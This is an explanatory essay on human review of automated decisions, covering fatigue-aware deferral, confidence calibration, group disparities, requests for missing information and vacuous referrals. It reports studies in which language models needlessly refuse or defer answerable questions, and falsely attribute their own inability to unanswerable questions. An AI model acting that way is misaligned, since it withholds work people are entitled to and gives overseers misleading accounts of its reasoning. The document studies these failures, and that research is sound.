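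Fatigue is a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, compared with a typical workload of 50. They model a reviewer whose accuracy improves as she warms up and then declines with each further case. In one example, it starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%. The system tracks how many cases she has had, and upper and lower limits control the total it sends her.

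On four image datasets, this approach was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. However, the experiments simulated reviewers with the same kind of fatigue curve that the method was designed around, which favours the method. The simulated reviewers also recovered only between sessions, so the results can't show whether a break would work as well as sending fewer cases.

Mou and colleagues' system uses a reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers to estimate how reliable she is now, without assuming that her reliability follows a particular pattern. Their paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

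Most of their experiments also used simulated reviewers, and for chest X-rays they exaggerated the decline in reviewers' accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. But they also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small pictures. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. In the simulated version of that task, withholding all feedback about the reviewer lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from learning when in a session accuracy usually drops, so an office could perhaps get that benefit from a simple timetable.

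With these methods, the system decides more cases by itself when the reviewer gets tired, so there is less human oversight at the end of the day than at the start. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and argue that experts should always be able to override the system. They also warn that employers could use the records of each reviewer's accuracy to monitor staff.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

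A model can give a benefit claim a 50% chance of success for two different reasons. The claim may include a type of tenancy agreement that was rare in the model's training data but that any experienced caseworker would recognise. Or the outcome may depend on whether the claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work, and experienced caseworkers who read the file split evenly. Referring the claim to a caseworker helps when the agreement is unfamiliar to the model, but when the wording is ambiguous, it mostly replaces the model's guess with the caseworker's.

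*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which even the expert would incur, and a reducible part, which is the extra loss from relying on the model. A referral removes only the reducible part, so it is worthwhile only if that part exceeds the cost of the review. If both parts are small, the model should decide. If the irreducible part is large, the system may do best to abstain, for example by asking the user to clarify.

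Their method needs several independent judgements on each of a set of past cases to separate the two parts. Suppose an office takes 100 claims that the model scored at 0.5 and shows each to five caseworkers. If all five agree on every claim, approving half and refusing half, the model was missing something that people can see. If they split on almost every claim, the claims themselves are ambiguous. The model learns to predict which of these patterns a new claim will fit.

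Peale and colleagues found that the method had little benefit over simpler approaches when the two parts of the loss rise and fall together, because the most ambiguous cases are then also the ones the model has learned least about. They also assume that the expert is at least as good as the model on every case, but there are reasons to doubt this, as discussed in the section on learning to defer.

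When a system abstains on a benefits or visa case, the case still has to be decided, because the applicant needs an answer. A loss that is irreducible from the file alone may be easy to reduce with a telephone call. If caseworkers still disagree after the call, the office probably needs a ruling on what the rule means, because otherwise each claimant's result will depend on who opens her file.

### Confidence signals from language models

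All of these rules depend on a number that reflects how likely the system is to be right. A traditional scoring model produces this number directly, but a language model writes text, so an office has to get the number another way.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for a recommendation and the probability that it is correct. Another is agreement across repeated answers, often called self-consistency. For example, the system asks the model the same question ten times and counts how many answers match. Software can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or part of a word, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of commercial models often don't give access to these probabilities.

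A model that misreads a bank statement the same way every time will give ten identical wrong answers, so nine matching answers out of ten don't mean a 90% chance of being right. Saketos and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy at each level of agreement as unknown and estimate it from cases that experts have reviewed.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. The models answered six sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

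An error of that size can lead the system to approve a claim that the cost rule should have sent to review. If a model estimates a 96% chance that a claimant qualifies, the system approves the claim because the estimate is above the 95% cut-off. If the true chance is 87%, the expected cost of approving is £130, compared with £50 for a review.

The average also hides that the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the actual chance was about 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for referral, which depends on the system being least confident about the hardest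 cases. On this test, the stated confidence of models built for step-by-step reasoning was off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of them from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

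Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and almost all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%. It was also severely overconfident on some types of question, so many of its wrong answers would have passed a high confidence cut-off.

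The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated, but its Brier score matched the leader's to three decimal places. Flash-Lite's failures are better evidence that calibration needs its own test. It was one of Google's newest models in the study and did worse than the company's older 2.5 generation, so an office can't assume that its cut-offs will remain valid after an upgrade. Quiz results also don't carry over directly to benefit claims, so the office would have to compare stated confidence with the correct outcomes on its own cases.

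A useful confidence signal has to be calibrated, and it also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give right and wrong answers the same confidence. For example, a model that judges 79% of claims correctly and states 79% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated. But no cut-off can separate its good recommendations from its bad ones, so the office would have to refer all the claims or none.

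### Accuracy gaps between groups

A signal that works well on average can work badly for some groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Each collection contained a misleading cue that often went with the right answer. They had the models decide only the cases above a confidence cut-off, which they raised step by step.

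Average accuracy improved on all five collections, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy gained less or became less accurate. On a task with pairs of sentences, referring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group went from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the lowest group's accuracy fell as the model referred more cases.

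In the X-ray collection, for example, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead and confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis, since they may not have been treated yet.

Suppose there are 100 such patients. The model is confident and wrong about 40, confident and right about 30, and unsure about the other 30, of whom it gets 20 right. Its accuracy for the group is 50%. If it refers the 30 it is unsure about, it gets only 30 of the remaining 70 right, or 43%. Accuracy falls because the model was right about most of the patients it referred, and its 40 confident errors remain.

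Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to have similar accuracy for all groups before any referral, referring more cases improved accuracy for every group. But the training data had to record each person's group, and many organisations don't have that information.

Later research has also raised a concern about who gets referred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be higher for groups that are under-represented in the data, so a rule based on uncertainty can amplify existing disparities. In a benefits office, people from those groups would wait for a caseworker more often than other claimants.

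How much referral rates differ between groups depends on the groups and the task. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured referral rates for models that predict how students will do on mathematics questions, with coverage set at 80%. The rates were almost the same for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender, at 19–22%. But they were higher in school years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than in years 5 to 8 (15–18%). The researchers attributed this to harder questions and didn't consider it unfair. They noted that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

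Referral can also help make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a system can't meet some standards of fairness if it has to decide every case. Other researchers have since designed systems that balance referrals across groups. The 2026 paper criticises most such work for checking only broad groups, such as men and women, and missing smaller subgroups within them. It proposes that a system refer cases only where the evidence rules out any consistent answer for a subgroup, so that small subgroups don't face more referrals just because there is less data about them.

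Separate thresholds can even out how often each group has to wait, but they do little to catch the confident errors that Jones and colleagues found. If the model wrongly assigns a 99% probability that a patient without a chest tube has no fluid around her lung, almost no practical threshold will send her case to a human.

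## What should happen when information is missing?

Suppose two housing claims each have a 50% chance of being valid. In the first, the claimant rents a room from her aunt. The office has a signed agreement and a record of regular payments, but also messages in which the aunt tells her not to worry about the rent. This case is hard because the office has all the evidence and it points both ways, so someone has to judge whether the tenancy is genuine.

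The other claim, which has no wages recorded for April and May, is an incomplete case because knowing whether the claimant earned anything in those months would settle it. A caseworker's judgement is of little use until she has that information, and the system could have requested it without her.

### Why one score isn't enough

Both claims have a score of 0.5, so the score can't show which of them is incomplete. *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method. The system scores how strongly the evidence supports a statement and how strongly it contradicts it, and bases its confidence on the difference. That difference is zero when both scores are 0.9, and also when the system has found no evidence and both scores are 0.

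Some newer systems measure missing evidence and conflicting evidence separately. *InfoGatherer* (2026) uses a form of probability in which a system can assign weight to "either answer" as well as to each answer. With no evidence about the missing wages, the system would put all the weight on "either answer". With strong evidence on both sides, as in the aunt's case, it would split the weight between the two answers, and a separate measure of conflict would rise. *PassiveQA* (2026) separately scores ambiguity, conflict between documents, and how well the documents cover the question. But its coverage score only counts matching words, so a bank statement that mentions wages in ten months out of twelve could pass.

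An incomplete case can also get a high confidence score, for example when a system treats months without wages as months without income. An office therefore can't find all its incomplete cases by reviewing only the uncertain ones. It has to check separately whether each necessary fact is there.

### When a question is worth asking

Few files are complete in every detail, and most gaps don't matter. The standard test for whether to fill one is the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. They write the value of a question q as:

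VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

Here p(y) is the probability of getting answer y, and V is the expected benefit of the best decision available at that point. In terms of costs, the value of a question is how much its answer lowers the expected cost of the decision, on average. The system should ask only if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

In the earlier example, a wrong approval costs £1,000, a wrong refusal costs £500, and a referral costs £150, including the caseworker's mistakes. If the claim with the missing wages has a 50% chance of being valid, referring it is the cheapest option.

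Suppose the office can ask the employer for a letter, which is equally likely to raise the probability that she qualifies to 98% or lower it to 2%. The office would then approve at an expected cost of £20 or refuse at an expected cost of £10, an average of £15. The letter is worth £150 − £15 = £135. If asking costs £20, including the claimant's time and the wait, the office should ask.

The letter is worth nothing if every possible answer leads to the same decision. Suppose another claim has a 97% chance of being valid, and a letter could only change that to 99% or 95%. The office would approve the claim either way, and the expected cost would still average £30 across the two answers.

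A fact can therefore be important and still not be worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a sweet manufacturer planning its recipe with outdated prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Correcting the price of maltose does change the recipe, so that is the price to ask about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise explains that the best question need not be about what is most uncertain.

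Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and generate the possible answers. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one version of the guessing game, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best system that asked questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

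The method has two weaknesses, though. It relies on the model's own probabilities, so if the model is wrongly 99% sure, the method will assign little value to asking. It also evaluates one question at a time, although some facts matter only in combination. In a ride-planning task by Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on journeys made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the day's other restrictions were known. Similarly, a claimant's savings may matter only if the employer's letter shows that her income was low enough. An office may do better to request both documents at once than to write to her twice.

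### Look it up, ask, refer or decide

If a missing fact is worth having, the office should first check whether it can look the fact up. Payroll records from the tax authority might settle the question about April and May without any effort from the claimant. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) gives a language model a rule for this choice: search for more documents if the answer is definite and objective, and otherwise ask the user. That rule would need changing for benefit claims. Whether the claimant was in hospital is an objective fact, but the office may have no right to see her medical records.

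If only the claimant has the information, the office should ask her. Referral to a caseworker makes sense when she can't provide it, or when getting it takes skill or authority, such as persuading an employer who has ignored two letters. The caseworker should then see exactly what is missing and what the office has already tried.

The office can also decide without the missing fact. That is reasonable if the fact isn't worth the effort of getting it, or if a published rule covers the gap, for example by counting an unexplained month as a month without income. But someone has to choose that rule, and the file should record that the system applied it.

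If a case with missing evidence isn't referred to human review, the system may make a silent decision, meaning that it decides the case automatically without the evidence it needs. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measures how often this happens in CACE-Bench, a simulation of 23,000 credit cases in seven Latin American jurisdictions. Each case needs evidence from several outside sources, which sometimes don't respond. In 3,582 cases, at least one source needed for the compliance check did not respond, so the correct outcome was referral. A pipeline that ignored whether sources were available decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. With an added layer to check and correct its work, it decided 6.5%.

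Akhtyamov used synthetic data, and simple programs rather than language models stood in for the AI agents. The simulation also assumed that the checking layer had an 85% chance of detecting each error and a 92% chance of correcting an error it had detected. The 6.5% figure therefore shows what a very good checking layer might achieve, not that anyone has built one. The measure is still useful, because any office that records which sources failed to respond can count how many of the affected cases its system decided automatically.

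Sending every incomplete case to a person can also cause problems, as Google found with an early eye-screening tool in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to assess. The study's rules required patients with rejected images to see a specialist, which could mean a long trip and time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could read images the system had rejected.

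Many of these cases needed a better photograph, which a darker room might have provided. The researchers later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the unreadable images and the patients' records before deciding who needed to travel. As with IDx-DR, simply sending these patients home could have left serious disease undetected.

### How to word the request

A missing-information prompt asks for a named fact or document without which nobody can properly decide the case. "More information needed" doesn't do this. The claimant might respond by sending her tenancy agreement again, or every document she owns, or nothing. A better request would be:

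> Your bank records show no wages in April or May. Please send a letter from your employer that covers those months. If you weren't paid, we will approve your claim. If you were paid, we will work out your support from what you earned. If you can't get a letter by 30 June, call us and we will contact your employer.

The request tells the claimant what to send, why the office needs it and what each answer would change. Writing it also makes staff apply the value-of-information test. If they can't describe two answers that would lead to different decisions, they shouldn't send the request. If the claim goes to a caseworker instead, the caseworker needs the same details, and the office can also use them to score the reasons its system gives for referrals.

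One drawback is that a dishonest claimant can learn from the request which answer to give. The office should therefore ask for a document from a third party where it can, and it may need to explain less when it suspects fraud.

Specific requests matter because people often don't volunteer what they know. Tang and colleagues had 19 people take part in 79 sessions in which an AI agent asked them questions and proposed plans. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role left the fact out of only 7% of its replies. Tests that use simulated people may therefore overstate how easy it is to get information. But the study didn't compare vague requests with specific ones, because the researchers had told participants to answer only specific questions.

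### Do language models notice what is missing?

A language model could write a good request for missing information, but only if it detects the gap and holds off on answering. In recent tests, models usually answered anyway.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. Their benchmark, VagueBench, measures how often a model asks a question before answering. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

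Telling one Qwen model to ask more questions raised the share of the vaguest requests it questioned from 2% to 47%, but it then also needlessly questioned 43% of the complete ones. Training worked much better. After being trained to recognise which questions bring out useful information, the same model questioned 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The simulated users always cooperated, though, so the benefit would probably be smaller with real people.

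Missing information can make models much worse at answering medical questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.69 on a set of clinical questions with limited information and 0.91 with full information. Yet models often give medical advice without asking for more. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms and classified the action each reply recommended. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models asked in 19.0% of cases, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. Most often, they instead recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor.

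Part of the problem is that models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested 10 older models on questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer unless the person gives a year. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also wrongly flagged many clear ones. When asked to answer the questions, they almost always did, and even the models most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Giving them relevant documents made them ask even less. This is a concern for an office whose system reads a thick file, because the amount of material may hide a missing page.

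Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that software can detect missing information from a model's internal activity. They used that signal to trigger clarifying questions, and the results were almost as good as with perfect knowledge of which questions were incomplete. But this approach didn't reliably beat letting the model answer normally, mainly because the models made poor use of the clarifications.

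Models also struggle to choose the right question. For their Ask2Decide benchmark, Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some of the facts. Software calculated which of the withheld facts would change the best plan. Many of these resembled a fact that wouldn't change it, such as the return time of a different vehicle. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

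The three models that regularly asked questions found 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalike facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding what they needed than what they didn't. On most of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but found only 37% of the important facts.

Another common failure is to stop requesting information too early. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request test results one at a time for 20 complex blood cancer cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. On average, the models requested 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that requested more information tended to be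 more accurate, although this may be partly because better models also request more.

A model may also ask for more information when it already has everything available. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models diagnose a patient, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician. The models saw 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the file for each of 50 synthetic patients, and they disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 resulting situations. Even with the complete file, Qwen asked for more information half the time, while Gemini did so in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. Choosing which fact to get also didn't clearly help Qwen, which diagnosed correctly 44% of the time after getting the fact it had chosen and 38% after getting a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

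An office can therefore give the model a list of what a file needs, and shouldn't rely on the model to work it out. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested this with a system that checks medical bills against treatment notes. The system has separate outcomes for a bill that breaks the rules, for notes that lack a required detail, and for a case it can't assess. Of 14 items with a missing detail, four models correctly identified 13, 5, 14 and 12 when they had a list of what the notes must contain, and 7, 0, 11 and 11 without it.

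The list didn't make the whole system more accurate for every model. One model got 28 of 36 synthetic cases right with the full system, but 35 when it received everything in a single prompt. The system also threw out some correct judgements because the model hadn't supported them with an exact quotation. A list is still sensible for finding gaps, but an office should test the rest of its process separately.

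### The burden on applicants

Every request for information gives the claimant work to do. She may have to get a letter from an employer who has closed down, or pay for a medical certificate. Requests can also create work for doctors, as with the paperwork Medicare's WISeR programme requires. An office could even use requests to delay payments or make people give up, since it pays nothing on an abandoned claim.

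The value-of-information test doesn't by itself prevent an office from wrongly refusing people who don't reply. Suppose 20 of every 100 claimants with a gap in their wages never reply, and they are as likely to qualify as the others. If the office refuses them all, 10 people lose support they are entitled to. Asking still appears worthwhile, because the average cost per claim is £82, including £20 for the request, compared with £150 for referring everyone straight away. Referring only the people who don't reply would be fairer and would reduce the average to £62. But an office that ignores the harm of wrong refusals would count each unanswered request as a saving.

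Requests for missing information can also intrude on people's privacy. Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, warn that developers could collect unnecessary personal information through a system good at asking questions. They recommend limiting what the system may ask for, auditing questions about sensitive subjects and giving people a clear way to decline.

These are good reasons to limit requests, but not to stop making them. Without the employer's letter, the office might wrongly refuse the claim, and appealing would probably be more work for the claimant than getting the letter. The office should first look for the fact in its own records, then ask for everything it still needs in one letter, and continue any support she already receives while it waits. If she doesn't reply, a caseworker should find out why before anyone refuses the claim.

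The office should also record how often an answer changes the decision and how many claimants drop out after a request. If few answers change the decision and many claimants drop out, the office should stop sending that request, even if nobody intended it as a deterrent.

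## Can a referral hide weak reasoning?

Offices rarely mark a referral as wrong. If a system wrongly refuses a housing claim, the claimant may appeal, and if it wrongly approves one, an auditor may find the overpayment. But if it refers the claim, a caseworker decides it, and usually nobody checks whether the referral was necessary or whether the stated reason was correct.

Many performance figures have the same gap. Accuracy on decided cases leaves out the referrals, and Chatrath and colleagues point out that a referral rate doesn't show what happens to the referred cases. A system can therefore look careful without showing that it understood the cases it passed on. The claim with no wages in April and May could go wrong in three ways even if the system rightly refers it, and a fourth failure affects claims that never needed a person:

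- **Vacuous referral:** the stated reason is "Further review is needed because the case is complex." The caseworker has to find the gap herself.
- **Right referral, wrong reason:** the system refers the claim because the tenancy agreement "appears incomplete", although the agreement is fine. The caseworker gets a new copy from the landlord and may approve the claim without noticing the missing wages.
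- **Slanted summary:** a note with the referral states that the claimant "failed to declare her income for April and May". The file shows only that no wages arrived.
- **Referral of an easy case:** another claimant's file is complete and she clearly qualifies, but the system refers her anyway. She waits, and a caseworker spends time on a claim that the system could have approved.

A supervisor can spot the vacuous referral just by reading the reason, but she has to compare the referral with the file to spot the others.

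### An experiment with bank cases

In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González of Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank, tried to measure vacuous referrals. They generated 300 synthetic cases, including credit applications, fraud alerts and money-laundering reviews, each with a risk score, an amount, a score for how complete the file was, and up to five warning flags. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, chose one of five outcomes for each case: approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. The researchers graded only the reasons for "defer", so the referral figures below exclude escalated cases, which also go to someone else.

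The study compared two arrangements. In the first, the model had only a written policy, which it applied itself. In the second, software outside the model used fixed rules to make some of the decisions. For example, it deferred any file that was less than 15% complete and escalated any payment above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7, without input from the model. It also overrode the model's decision if the file was less than 30% complete.

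The software also applied three controls to the cases that reached the model. It sent back arguments that were too short or repetitive, produced three candidate decisions in advance so that the model couldn't leave one out, and hid the random numbers behind those candidates until the model had scored them.

The researchers gave each referral three scores between 0 and 1, using a checklist of words and features:

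- **Specificity** measures whether the reason names details of the case. Naming a warning flag earns 0.20, mentioning the risk level 0.15 and including a number 0.10.
- **Explanation** measures whether it says why those details prevent a decision. An "if … then" structure earns 0.20 and a phrase such as "due to" earns 0.15.
- **Resolution** measures whether it says what would settle the case. "Would approve if" earns 0.25 and a request for additional information earns 0.15.

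They built two measures from these scores. The vacuous rate, which they call the Cosmetic Deadlock Rate, is the share of referrals that score below 0.3 on specificity or explanation. It ignores resolution, so a referral can pass without telling the reviewer what would settle the case. The information score, or Deferral Information Utilisation, is the average across all referrals of:

(specificity × explanation × resolution)^(1/3)

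If any of the three scores is zero, the result is zero, so plenty of detail in a referral can't make up for a missing explanation.

One referral from the experiment stated that the case "requires further review due to the complexity of the situation", that more information might be needed, and that the risk factors deserved careful consideration. It scored 0.25 for specificity, 0.45 for explanation and 0.20 for resolution, so it counted as vacuous. Its information score, the cube root of the product of those three scores, was 0.28.

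With the written policy alone, 27.3% of referrals were vacuous. With the fixed rules added, that fell to 7.4%, the information score rose from 0.298 to 0.766, and the share of cases with the correct outcome rose from 42% to 91%.

### Where the improvement came from

These results don't show that the model learned to write better reasons. Referrals triggered by a fixed rule come with a template, and the researchers gave every template a perfect score without running the checklist. About 41% of the referrals the model still wrote itself were vacuous, which the researchers describe as comparable to the result with the written policy. Since the overall rate was 7.4%, the rules must have produced roughly four in five of the referrals.

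The paper includes a worked example with 15 referrals that shows how this happens:

| Source of the referral | Referrals | Vacuous | Vacuous rate | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model | 7 | 3 | 43% | 0.34 |
| All | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.69 |

If the rules had triggered 16 referrals instead of 8, the overall vacuous rate would have fallen to 13%, even though the model's seven reasons would be the same. An office that buys such a system should therefore ask for the vacuous rate for the model's reasons alone.

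The drop from 27.3% to 7.4% also wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6, because the model made few referrals under the written policy. (Three vacuous referrals out of 11 would give 27.3%, and the reported uncertainty is consistent with so few referrals.) The difference in information scores was significant, but it includes the templates' automatic perfect scores too.

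The researchers repeated the comparison with higher risk scores, missing information, and cases close to the rules' cut-offs. The vacuous rate was 45–50% with the written policy and 9–26% with the fixed rules, but the difference was significant only when information was missing. In that condition, the fixed-rule system had its highest information score (0.852) and its lowest accuracy (39%). De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González conclude that the quality of the reasons can hold up while accuracy falls, so an organisation has to measure both.

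That advice is sensible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The answer key was based on the original files, before the researchers removed any information. If a file originally justified an approval, a referral would count as wrong even if the supporting documents were now gone. The key also helps to explain the 91% accuracy in the main experiment, because its correct outcomes came from rules about risk, flags and completeness that were much like the fixed rules.

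The checklist can also misjudge referrals. Adding "in particular" to the empty referral quoted above would raise its specificity to 0.35, and it would no longer count as vacuous. But the reason suggested earlier for the housing claim, "No wages in April or May. The form doesn't mention the gap", would score zero for explanation and count as vacuous, because it is short and doesn't contain words like "because". One of the templates with a perfect score contains a request for "further documentation" to raise the completeness score above 0.15, but a reviewer wouldn't know which document to ask for.

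Fixed rules can still be worthwhile, because they take clear-cut cases away from a model that handles them badly. But the study tested only one older model on invented cases, and it measured whether the reasons sounded informative, not whether they were correct.

### Right referral, wrong reason

Researchers can directly check a model's reason for declining to answer a question if they know what the question is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a maths problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. A model that declines because of some problem with x has made the right choice for the wrong reason.

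The test has about 2,900 questions, some of them unanswerable, and another language model judges whether each explanation identifies the real gap. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, declined to answer 47.2% of the unanswerable questions but identified the gap in only 2.3%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 declined 58.4% and identified the gap in 50.1%. The two models declined at fairly similar rates, but DeepSeek-V3's explanations would help a reviewer far more.

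Qwen did much better when its prompt included five worked examples. It identified the gap in 36.7% of the unanswerable questions, while declining about as often as before. Much of the problem was therefore that it hadn't learned what a good explanation looks like. An office could try the same by putting a few well-written referrals in the system's instructions.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports both how often a model declines and how often it gives the right reason. On maths problems with missing or faulty information, Qwen3-14B declined 54.2% of the problems and gave the right reason for 48.2%. The researchers then developed a method that detects when a model has recognised a faulty problem and prompts it to decline. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of faulty problems declined from 21% to 74%. This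 was a clear improvement overall, but the share of refusals with a correct reason fell from 92% to 84%.

Approvals and refusals can also hide weak reasoning. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests six models on 3,780 generated insurance claims, with separate questions about each rule that applies, whether the insurer should pay, and how much. The models got 74–80% of the payment decisions right. Accuracy on individual rules was as high as 95%, but the best model got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases, partly because a case has about 23 rules on average and small error rates add up. The models answered each question separately, so a wrong answer about a rule didn't necessarily affect the payment decision. Still, a correct payment decision is poor evidence that a model understood the claim, and a correct referral is even weaker evidence because it leaves the payment undecided.

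### Referring cases that the system could decide

A system may refer a case just because it has the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small models logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false", then added "unknown" as a third option. The models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect.

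When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions that the models had avoided, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could solve some of these questions but were probably guessing on many others. Their explanations for avoiding the questions were less defensible, because when asked whether the cause was their own inability or an unanswerable question, they chose the unanswerable question in 94.6–100% of cases. A benefits system with the same flaw would label a complete file insufficient when the system itself was unable to assess it.

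Adding "unknown" as an answer option had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. But a choice between approving and refusing looks more like a true-or-false question, so an office should test its system with and without the option to refer.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they refer cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict people's decisions in several settings, including loan approvals. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or refer the case. The estimated accuracy at which a model would refer half its cases was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100%, which implies that it would refer most cases even if it were always right.

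Under the cost rule described earlier, if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, a system should refer a case when its chance of being right is below 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and referring 64.7% of the time. Giving it the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised this to 87.1%. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost before choosing, and it chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt included the accuracy of the hint. Real files don't include this information, and without it the model chose correctly about 84% of the time.

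Training can also encourage needless referrals if it doesn't penalise them. Liang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 1 for declining a question it could have answered. On unanswerable questions, the model received 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for identifying what was missing. It needlessly declined 20.4% of the answerable questions. Without the penalty, that rose to 36.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. The version without the penalty was better at declining unanswerable questions, so it would have ranked first on a test made up only of those.

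Too few referrals can be just as wasteful. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines AI agents that write software and run into obstacles they can't remove. On average, the agents had enough evidence of the obstacle after 7.5 steps, but then made about 39 more attempts to use their tools. Letting them refer the problem to a person reduced this waste, but also created a risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed.

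### Slanted summaries and unstated reasons

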